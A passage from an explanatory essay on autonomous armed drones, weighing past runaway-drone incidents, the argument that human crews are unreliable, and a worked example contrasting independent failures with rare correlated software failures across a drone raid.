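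The runaway drones in the earlier cases did little damage by this measure. The 2009 Reaper was armed, but its weapons needed a crew to fire them, so the worst it could do was crash in the wrong place. If it had been free to select targets, it would have stayed dangerous for as long as it had fuel and missiles.

Supporters of autonomy answer that people are not a reliable safeguard. Crews caused or worsened the crashes at Nogales in 2006, in March 2016 and in September 2023, and ground-collision avoidance saves pilots by overruling them. This argument is strong for flying but weak for choosing targets, because a program can calculate whether an aircraft is about to hit a mountain, but no comparable calculation shows whether a person on the ground is a soldier. At United Nations talks in 2018, the US government argued that automatic functions can protect civilians, for instance by making a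 munition destroy or disarm itself.

The rest of the disagreement is largely about averages and worst cases. Suppose that each of 100 armed drones in a raid has a one in 1,000 chance of straying because of interference. On average, one drone strays in every ten raids, and ten almost never stray together. New software removes that problem but has a flaw that sends all 100 astray once in 10,000 raids. The average number of strays falls to a tenth of what it was, but they now all happen in the same raid. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse 100 strays at once are than 100 spread over years, and on whether the one in 10,000 figure is right, which 14 test runs cannot establish.
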